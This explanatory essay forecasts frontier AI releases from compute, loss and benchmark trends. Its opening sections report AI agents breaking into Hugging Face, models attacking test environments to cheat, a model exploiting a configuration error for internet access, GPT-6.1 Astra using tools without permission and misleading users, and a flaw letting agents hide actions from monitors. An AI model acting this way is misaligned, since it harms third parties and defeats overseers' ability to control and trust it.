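In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and later restored it with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

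Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause. New monitoring will have a more lasting effect because, by OpenAI's estimate, it adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

Astra had no part in the attack, but concerns about its abilities soon caused another delay. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration that it planned to delay the release. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard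 tasks with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* quotes Altman as saying "it took us some extra time" to meet the necessary standards. OpenAI had not published an earlier target date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay exactly. If it began with the restrictions of 20 July, it lasted at most 45 days.

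Axios reported that only a limited set of organisations got access at first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". The global ChatGPT rollout did not begin until 7 October.

In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure systems, the number of chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2%. The Next Web reports that the increase offset about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class work had occupied about a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that total use fell by only about 2%. Outsiders can't detect that kind of pause from satellite images or estimates of a site's power use.

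OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company restarted training on 1 October, after 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It did not disclose the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For those three weeks, a forecaster relying on public statements would have assumed that training of the most capable models was still paused.

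OpenAI planned to launch its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled the release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests it sometimes went too far, for example by trying to use a tool or service without permission, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the required standard for staying within its permissions (*Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, Origo, 2026).

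GPT-6 Astra had done better than its predecessor on such measures, but the next version reversed that progress. The training may still be useful, because Origo reports that OpenAI may train the underlying model further and build later products on it.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the cancelled launch, depending on the intended day in October. It has not said whether the new model was developed from GPT-6.1 Astra. This time, outside developers and paying users of its work and coding products got access on the first day (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Ordinary ChatGPT conversations got a version adapted from the smaller Sol model on 23 November (Mynavi News, *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化*, 2026).

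The rollout was faster despite the model's serious risks. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) lists both GPT-6.2 models as Critical in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI had probably already done much of the slow work when it built the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

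It is hard to tell whether companies will hold future models longer before release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He doubts that any company understands alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 22 October the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

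### What this does to a forecast from compute

Even if a forecaster knew the exact day pretraining would end, the launch could come anywhere from one month to seven and a half months later, judging by GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. With those lags, the hypothetical New Carlisle run that ended in early July 2026 would lead to a release between early August 2026 and mid-February 2027.

This problem is easy to miss in the growth formula, which measures the time from one release to the next. If the delay between training and release is the same for every model, it doesn't affect the estimate. But if the delay shrinks from seven months to one, the model launches six months earlier than the formula predicts. For a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4, raising the assumed annual growth from fourfold to fivefold shifts the release date by about as much.

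Pauses and failed tests can only push a date back, so they should extend the late side of a forecast more than the early side. If a forecaster gives a model an 80% chance of being ready by a deadline, and a 25% chance that a safety problem will then push the launch past it, the chance of an on-time launch is 60%. OpenAI prepared three Astra flagships for release in the second half of 2026. It delayed one, cancelled another and launched the third without an announced delay. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but a forecaster could hardly justify assuming that the risk of delay or cancellation is zero.

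Delays of this length matter much less for a forecast made several years ahead. Uncertainty about compute growth alone spread the estimated date of a hundredfold increase over almost two years, while the known delays of 2026 lasted weeks. A cancelled release still matters to anyone betting on a particular model. A contract on the release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have lost whatever its deadline, but a contract on any better OpenAI flagship by the end of the year would have paid out in November.

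## Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and what GPT-6 did

Under Premise 3, a developer will build and release a larger model when it can. OpenAI did so with GPT-4.5. Just over five months later, it released GPT-5, which it had probably trained with less compute. GPT-4.5 was expensive to run and disappointed its users, while reasoning methods offered a cheaper way to improve a smaller model.

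### GPT-4.5

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "Orion" during development. Its engineers later discussed the training run in a recorded talk, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has published annotated extracts. In the talk, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" in scale. No single cluster had enough chips, so the team spread the run over several.

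A tenfold increase fits the outside estimates. Epoch AI's ranges for chip count and training time imply 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, or roughly 6 to 28 times GPT-4's compute.

The engineers couldn't simply run GPT-4's software on more machines. Early in the run, training was far slower than planned, and at one point their status tracker showed two years remaining. Fixing a few faults made training much faster. One bug crashed the run only once every hundred or thousand steps, which made it easy to ignore and hard to find.

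One speaker said that compute had been OpenAI's main limit up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5, data limited the company in some areas. The speakers expected further progress to come from many small gains in how much a model learns from the same text, "10% here, 20% there".

OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Altman described it as "a different kind of intelligence" with "a magic to it", but many customers didn't think the difference was worth paying ten to fifteen times as much. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. He called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

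GPT-4.5's extra compute improved its predictions, in line with the scaling laws. Loss figures that OpenAI published in late 2026 put it about level with GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. GPT-4.5 disappointed because the improvement was worth little to users at the price. Lockwood considers the model strong evidence against scaling laws, which goes too far, at least for premise 1.

The evidence that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5 is circumstantial. Epoch AI makes the claim in a footnote without arguing for it. The dates of the run support the claim, since they fit OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of a new frontier model. But a speaker in the talk said that OpenAI treated each whole version number as a hundredfold increase. A tenfold increase is half of that on a logarithmic scale, so the name GPT-4.5 suits the run.

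Both could be true. A run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have needed about 580,000 H100s for 100 days, and by You's estimate, OpenAI had only around 500,000 GPUs in total at the start of 2025. Any GPT-5 that OpenAI planned in 2024 therefore had to fall short of the traditional hundredfold increase. The company may have hoped that ten times the compute and two years of better methods would justify the name.

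### Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5

Seven weeks after GPT-5's release, Epoch AI explained in three steps why the model used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The first is that post-training had become a cheaper way to improve a model. Post-training had been tiny compared with pretraining, and the methods behind reasoning models made tripling it at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If a company is spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million.

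Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

| | Older methods | Reasoning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $200 million | $20 million |
| Post-training | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total | $202 million | $22 million |
| Post-training's share | 1% | 9% |

The total falls by a factor of about nine. Epoch AI warns that it estimated the tenfold saving from limited data and that the size of the saving depends on the benchmark. The dollar figures are illustrative, and $200 million is probably too low for the real GPT-4.5 run, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. OpenAI's total budget for research and training compute kept rising, to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because developing the new methods required experiments.

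OpenAI could therefore match GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but applying the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself should have produced an even better model. Epoch AI then argues that the methods were not ready for a model of that size. In reinforcement learning, the model has to attempt many tasks, and each attempt takes more time and compute when the model is larger. Developers also have to write suitable tasks and check that the training works, which takes many trial runs. These runs are faster and cheaper on a smaller model.

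OpenAI could instead have kept the smaller model and continued post-training until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks the company didn't have enough good training tasks or enough time for experiments to do this.

The third step is that OpenAI had little time. Anthropic's models had been consistently better than OpenAI's at programming, which threatened OpenAI's revenue, and the public had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A new pretraining run would have taken months, even before post-training. Transformer suggests that OpenAI could have waited another year and released a larger GPT-5, but that competition made this unattractive.

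A bigger run would also have taken chips away from other work. You estimates that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, or 40% of what OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Transformer cites another estimate that serving users took 44% of the company's compute. That would have left 16% for all experiments and other models during the months of the run. You said that tying up so many chips for one run "would be pretty irresponsible".

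Epoch AI worked all of this out from outside OpenAI, and its account fits the reasons Altman gave in April 2025 for GPT-5's delay. The claim that GPT-5 used less compute is less certain, because a small model can still take a lot of compute to train. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model that uses 250 billion parameters for each token and trains on 300 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is towards the top of the range for GPT-4.5. A developer would have to train on the available text several times to reach that many tokens, but this is possible.

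GPT-5's training compute was also less unusual than it looked. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The fivefold annual growth in compute describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth passed three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its competitors. Forecasters who used the growth of the largest runs to predict when the next leading model would arrive assumed that the largest runs would keep producing the best models.

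### The cost of serving large models

Leading models began getting smaller in 2023, before reasoning methods arrived. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

Neither company had published a size, so Erdil estimated it from speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil then modelled how quickly and cheaply a chip could run smaller versions of GPT-4. He found that GPT-4o's speed and price were consistent with a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though he thought his parameter estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

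Erdil's main explanation is the demand that followed ChatGPT. A model half the size costs about half as much to run, so heavy use favours overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta did this with Llama 3, which kept Llama 2's 70 billion parameters but was trained with much more compute.

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4's estimated compute, achieves the lowest loss with about 445 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens. A model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on about 2.5 times as much text, which raises training compute by 26%. Counting operations alone, the smaller model's savings at inference offset the extra training compute once it has generated about 12 trillion tokens.

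But overtraining can make up for a model's smaller size only up to a point. A model a quarter of the size needs about 4.5 times the training compute to reach the same loss, and one an eighth of the size can't reach it with any amount of text. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from DeepMind's constants and assume a simpler kind of network than the one OpenAI is thought to use. Still, they suggest that overtraining alone couldn't have made GPT-4o as good as GPT-4 at an eighth of the size.

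The rest had to come from better methods. Erdil thinks OpenAI probably used distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can learn from text the large model has written or from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token.

Reasoning models made small size even more valuable. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, a 500-token answer takes 5,500 tokens. That would cost about 83 cents at GPT-4.5's price and about 8 cents at GPT-4o's. Users also have to wait for the reasoning to finish, so a model that generates text only as fast as people read is too slow.

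Reinforcement learning uses compute in a similar way, because the model generates large amounts of text during training. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, argues that developers may therefore overtrain their models by a factor of 100 relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

Serving costs were clearly a drawback of GPT-4.5, but their effect on GPT-5 is less clear. Epoch AI mentions them only as a possible further reason for GPT-5's lower training compute, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one. That would have solved the cost problem but not the shortage of time.

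Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking. The switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's, which favoured smaller models, could happen only once, and he doubted that demand would jump so quickly again. Cheaper computing would also make larger models affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 probably did, but companies publish so few model sizes that outsiders can't check the forecast.

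### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI released much better evidence about its pretraining in November 2026, when its blog post *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the post to 22 November. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development, expressed partly in terms of this measure.

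Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. At a loss of 0.91, perplexity is about 2.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of its training data. In the GPT-4.5 talk, a speaker had already called the internal codebase OpenAI's best test because its contents are not on the internet.

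With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so their results are directly comparable.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability given to the right token |
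|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the loss curve was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with the exception of GPT-4.5. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

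These figures are the strongest support so far for Epoch AI's account. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the GPT-5 models that followed it in 2025, even though OpenAI had longer to improve its methods for the later ones. OpenAI had evidently gone back to base models that were weaker at prediction and got better products from them. The figures fit a smaller model well, but they don't prove that GPT-5 used less compute, since overtraining a small model can use a lot of compute for a modest reduction in loss.

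If efficiency tripled every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the same compute would have become about 20 times as effective between March 2023 and December 2025. OpenAI's loss should then have fallen even if its training runs had not grown. It stayed flat, plausibly because the company used the gains to make models smaller and cheaper.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. It attributes less of the fall to AI systems helping to design new models, though it says their contributions to the latest models have been meaningful.

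### Objections to the curve

The curve may be less flat in the middle than it looks. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token covers. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. The change of tokenizer would then hide a real improvement of that size. Suleyman suggests avoiding the problem by measuring the loss per byte of text.

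The tokenizer can't explain the fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the newer one. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of scaling, worries more broadly that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, partly because OpenAI admits that it kept only a small amount of code for the test, so a few unusual files could affect the average.

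Code is also only one kind of text. OpenAI has worked hard to make its models better at programming, so loss may have fallen faster on code than on novels or news. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem, saying that code is a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. It says it chose its own codebase because its researchers rely on that measure most today.

Memorisation is also a risk. A speaker in the GPT-4.5 talk warned that if the test text is too similar to the training text, a model that memorises more will seem smarter. OpenAI's code is private, but programmers everywhere use similar patterns and the same public libraries. A newer model trained on more public code could therefore score slightly higher on the test without understanding programming any better.

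OpenAI itself lists four limits of this measure. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. The loss doesn't correspond to any particular task. It also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, including reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering this loss. OpenAI also doesn't know the irreducible loss of its code. It expects the curve to flatten as models approach that minimum, with each small reduction in loss bringing a larger improvement in ability.

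Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. This is true, but the objection matters more for OpenAI's proposed safety limits than for using the loss to track its pretraining.

### Why the loss doesn't reveal the compute

It is tempting to run the scaling formula backwards and calculate how much effective compute OpenAI had gained by 2026. If the loss falls from L₁ to L₂, effective compute has grown by a factor of

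((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/γ),

where E is the irreducible loss and γ is the scaling exponent. The trouble is that nobody knows E for OpenAI's code. The values for DeepMind's text are no help, since they are about 1.7 or 1.8, well above every loss in OpenAI's series. All that the series shows is that the floor must be below the lowest loss any model has reached. If OpenAI is right that its models will reach 0.68, the floor must be lower than that too.

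The next table is purely an illustration. It assumes an exponent of 0.15, close to the published Chinchilla value, and tries four possible floors.

| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | GPT-4 to the mathematics model (0.91 to 0.76) | Next step (0.76 to 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 21 times | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 4.6 times | 82 times | 46 times |
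| 0.65 | 6 times | 310 times | 850 times |

The same fall from 0.91 to 0.76 could therefore represent a small step or more than a full generation. The estimate also depends on the exponent. With the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.178, the 82 in the table falls to about 41. The forecast for the next step is even less certain, because a higher floor leaves less loss to remove.

Even an exact figure for effective compute would not show how many operations OpenAI used, because effective compute also includes improvements in methods. Suppose methods improved threefold a year for three years, 27-fold in total. With a floor of 0.6, compute itself would have grown about threefold. With a floor of 0.5, the mathematics model would have used slightly less compute than GPT-4, which is hard to believe of one of OpenAI's best models in 2026. Either the floor is higher than 0.5, methods improved more slowly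 than threefold a year, or the exponent for code is different. Outsiders need evidence about the hardware to estimate the number of operations.

### GPT-6 Astra's training hardware

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called "GPT-6", would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Expanding post-training had taken little compute because it started so small, but by one estimate developers could increase its compute tenfold every four months. At that rate it would grow from a hundredth of pretraining to the same size in eight months. Tripling post-training would then take as much compute as tripling pretraining, so doing so would no longer save compute. Epoch AI thought post-training could not keep growing this fast for much more than a year. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, made a similar argument on X, writing that pretraining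 was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up".

OpenAI was also about to have far more chips. The Abilene site was opening in stages, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there on Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*.

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's training run was its largest ever and had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios. Brockman discussed the run in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes him as calling it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs".

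OpenAI did not name the type of chip, according to Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified it in a post that appears in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72" and that 400,000 GPUs were coming online next.

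Huang almost certainly meant 100,000 GPUs, or about 1,400 racks, but PC Gamer and Soha both took him to mean 100,000 NVLink72 systems, each of which is a rack of 72 GPUs. That many systems would contain 7.2 million GPUs and, at about 140 kilowatts a rack, draw 14 gigawatts. This is more than ten times Infobae's estimate, which includes cooling, for the planned 400,000 GPUs. The 100,000 GPUs would have had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s, roughly half the capacity that Epoch AI thinks the Abilene site had in May 2026.

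If Huang is right about the chips, each does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would do 10²⁰ useful operations a second and pass the low estimate for GPT-4.5's compute in 14 days and the high estimate in 66 days.

| Length of run | Compute at 16-bit precision (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of GPT-4 at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
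| 66 days | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 29 | 57 |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 39 | 78 |
| 120 days | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 52 | 104 |

Epoch AI's prediction was therefore probably correct. GPT-6 Astra could have used less compute than GPT-4.5 only if the run was short or used most of its chips for a small part of the time, and OpenAI's description of it as the largest run suggests that it used more. OpenAI's loss figures also show that pretraining was improving again by then, although part of the improvement came from better methods.

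OpenAI hasn't said how long the run lasted, what precision it used or whether all the chips worked on it from start to finish. Infobae reports a length of 90 to 120 days but gives no source. It estimates the cost at $500 million to $1 billion by multiplying that length by 100,000 GPUs and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so the estimate is no more reliable than the length. "Largest" could refer to the number of chips rather than the number of operations.

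How the compute was divided between pretraining and post-training is just as unclear. OpenAI's launch page credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but OpenAI doesn't say there how much compute went into each. Brockman said that a great deal of it went into safety and alignment. The split doesn't affect Epoch AI's prediction, which covered the whole training run. It does affect You's forecast, which was that nobody would complete a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. A 100-day run at 16-bit precision would fall just short of that figure even if all of it was pretraining. At 8-bit precision, Astra would have passed it if pretraining took more than about 58% of the compute.

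## Predicting capabilities from earlier generations

Under premise 4, a lower loss should bring greater capability, in about the same proportion as in earlier generations. A hundredfold increase in compute improves a model's predictions only slightly, but increases of roughly that size separated the earlier GPT models, and users noticed the difference.

Forecasters can't tell from the loss alone how much such a step matters in practice, so most use benchmark scores. They plot existing models' scores against training compute or loss, fit a curve, and read off the score at the compute they expect the next generation to use.

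### Two curves through the same points

A benchmark score can't rise in a straight line forever. Weak models score close to zero, or whatever guessing would earn. Scores then climb, and they level off near the highest score the test allows. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve,

S = M / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))).

S is the score and x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. M is the ceiling on the score, x₀ is the value of x at which the score reaches half of M, and k sets how steeply the curve climbs.

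The scores in the next table are invented. They belong to four imaginary models, each with ten times the compute of the one before.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Invented score | Curve with a ceiling of 100% | Curve with a ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 10²³ | 4% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 10²⁴ | 9% | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 10²⁵ | 20% | 20.0% | 19.5% |
| 10²⁶ | – | 38% | 30% |
| 10²⁷ | – | 60% | 36% |

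The first curve has k = 0.9 and x₀ = 26.54, and the second has k = 1.1 and x₀ = 25.05. Both fit the invented scores to within 0.7 percentage points. On a test of 500 questions, chance would typically shift a score of 20% by almost 2 points, so nobody could tell from these four models which curve is right. With a hundred times more compute, the first curve predicts a score of 60% and the second predicts 36%.

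A ceiling well below 100% is plausible, because the answer key may contain mistakes or many of the questions may need a skill that more compute doesn't supply. Forecasters can measure the ceiling only with models that come near it, and by then the forecast is of little use.

METR, a safety evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR fitted an exponential to the horizons of leading models and found that they doubled every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same models' horizons by release date. Their curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. The S-curve also fitted the past data better than METR's exponential, though they warn that the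 two fits optimise different objectives.

A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's figures for leading models released around June 2025 ranged from about 1.5 to 2.5 hours, so the S-curve implied a ceiling of roughly three to five hours. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but not by enough to explain the difference. Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one, and the failure of their curve supports that point.

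### What forecasters got right and wrong

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) was an early attempt to forecast the performance of GPT-3's successors. It used test scores from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which covered eight models of different sizes. Finnveden grouped the tests into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and rescaled the scores so that zero meant guessing and one meant the best possible result. He plotted them against loss instead of compute because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which was an inefficient use of compute.

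Most categories improved at similar rates, and Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves to them. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and thought the S-curves were more likely to be too low than too high. He also warned that few of the benchmarks would be solved within the next hundredfold increase in compute, so the forecasts that mattered most were the least reliable. He had to use Kaplan's scaling law to convert loss into compute. The Chinchilla law, published two years later, implies that the same scores need less compute, so this conversion made his forecasts too slow.

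GPT-4 provided a small test of this approach, because OpenAI published comparable scores for only four of the benchmarks. Compared with curves fitted to GPT-3 and to PaLM, a Google model, GPT-4 did better than expected on school science questions, but worse on a test of what pronouns refer to and on one that combines reading with arithmetic. Its average was on the trend, which supports the method. However, GPT-4 had better training methods and more post-training than the earlier models, so it arguably should have been above the trend.

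OpenAI made its own forecast before GPT-4 finished training, and described it in the GPT-4 report. It used HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short programs and automatic tests check whether they work. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group it fitted a power law to smaller models,

−mean of ln(pass rate) = aC^(−k),

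where C is compute and the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. OpenAI described the forecast as very accurate for the group that it plotted and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 fell short of it on the easiest group. The method works only where small models sometimes succeed, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore has least to offer on the problems that a new generation would be the first to solve.

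The report also describes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was a good decision, based on the odds rather than the outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, up to and including GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered almost perfectly, whereas extrapolation would have predicted a further decline.

Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, found that performance on individual tasks is harder to forecast than an average across many. When he extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, his forecasts of the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, missed by 6 percentage points on average, compared with 18 points for individual tasks. A full GPT generation spans two tenfold increases, so forecasters in 2023 had little basis for predicting whether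 GPT-5 would be able to do a particular task.

### Predicting from a few underlying abilities

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for a few underlying factors that would reproduce the benchmark scores of 77 publicly available base models. One factor, which they interpreted as general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, roughly reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97%.

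They then split the link between compute and performance in two. For model m in family f (Meta's Llama 2 models, for example),

ability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f,

log-odds of success on a task = β × ability + α.

The first line differs between model families because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The second line is the same for all families, so a researcher can fit it to dozens of models from different companies. Earlier work often had three to five models from a single family.

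Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. Their predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. They published the formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 new models, including the largest Llama 3.1, with good results. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how GPT-4 would do on agent tests, in which a model must take a series of actions to reach a goal.

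This method is of limited use for forecasting GPT-5, however, because the GPT-4 prediction started from GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which required the finished model. Without such scores, a forecaster has to return to the first equation and guess how efficiently a future family of models will turn compute into ability.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared ways round this problem, using either compute or release date to predict the scores of leading models. Some methods predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a model's Chatbot Arena rating or the main factor behind its benchmark scores. They tested each method on 38 models, repeatedly fitting it to older models and checking it on newer ones. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the root mean square, which penalises large misses).

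| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main ability factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best prediction methods did not use compute. This is awkward for an argument based on scale, but it makes sense because a model's release date reflects better techniques as well as more compute. The comparison is noisy because there are few leading models and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

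Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast January 2026 results for a simple agent and for the best agent anyone would build around a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, they expected the simple agent to score 54% and the best agent 87%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they expected 55% and 66%.

By then, the best SWE-bench Verified score reported by a leading developer was Anthropic's 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the higher forecast. With the minimal agent used for the benchmark's own leaderboard, the same model scored about 74%, some 20 points above the lower forecast. On Cybench, Anthropic reported about 82%, well above both forecasts. These comparisons are loose because the agents differ, but the pattern fits a warning that came with the forecasts: the method might be too conservative because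 most of its data came from before reasoning models.

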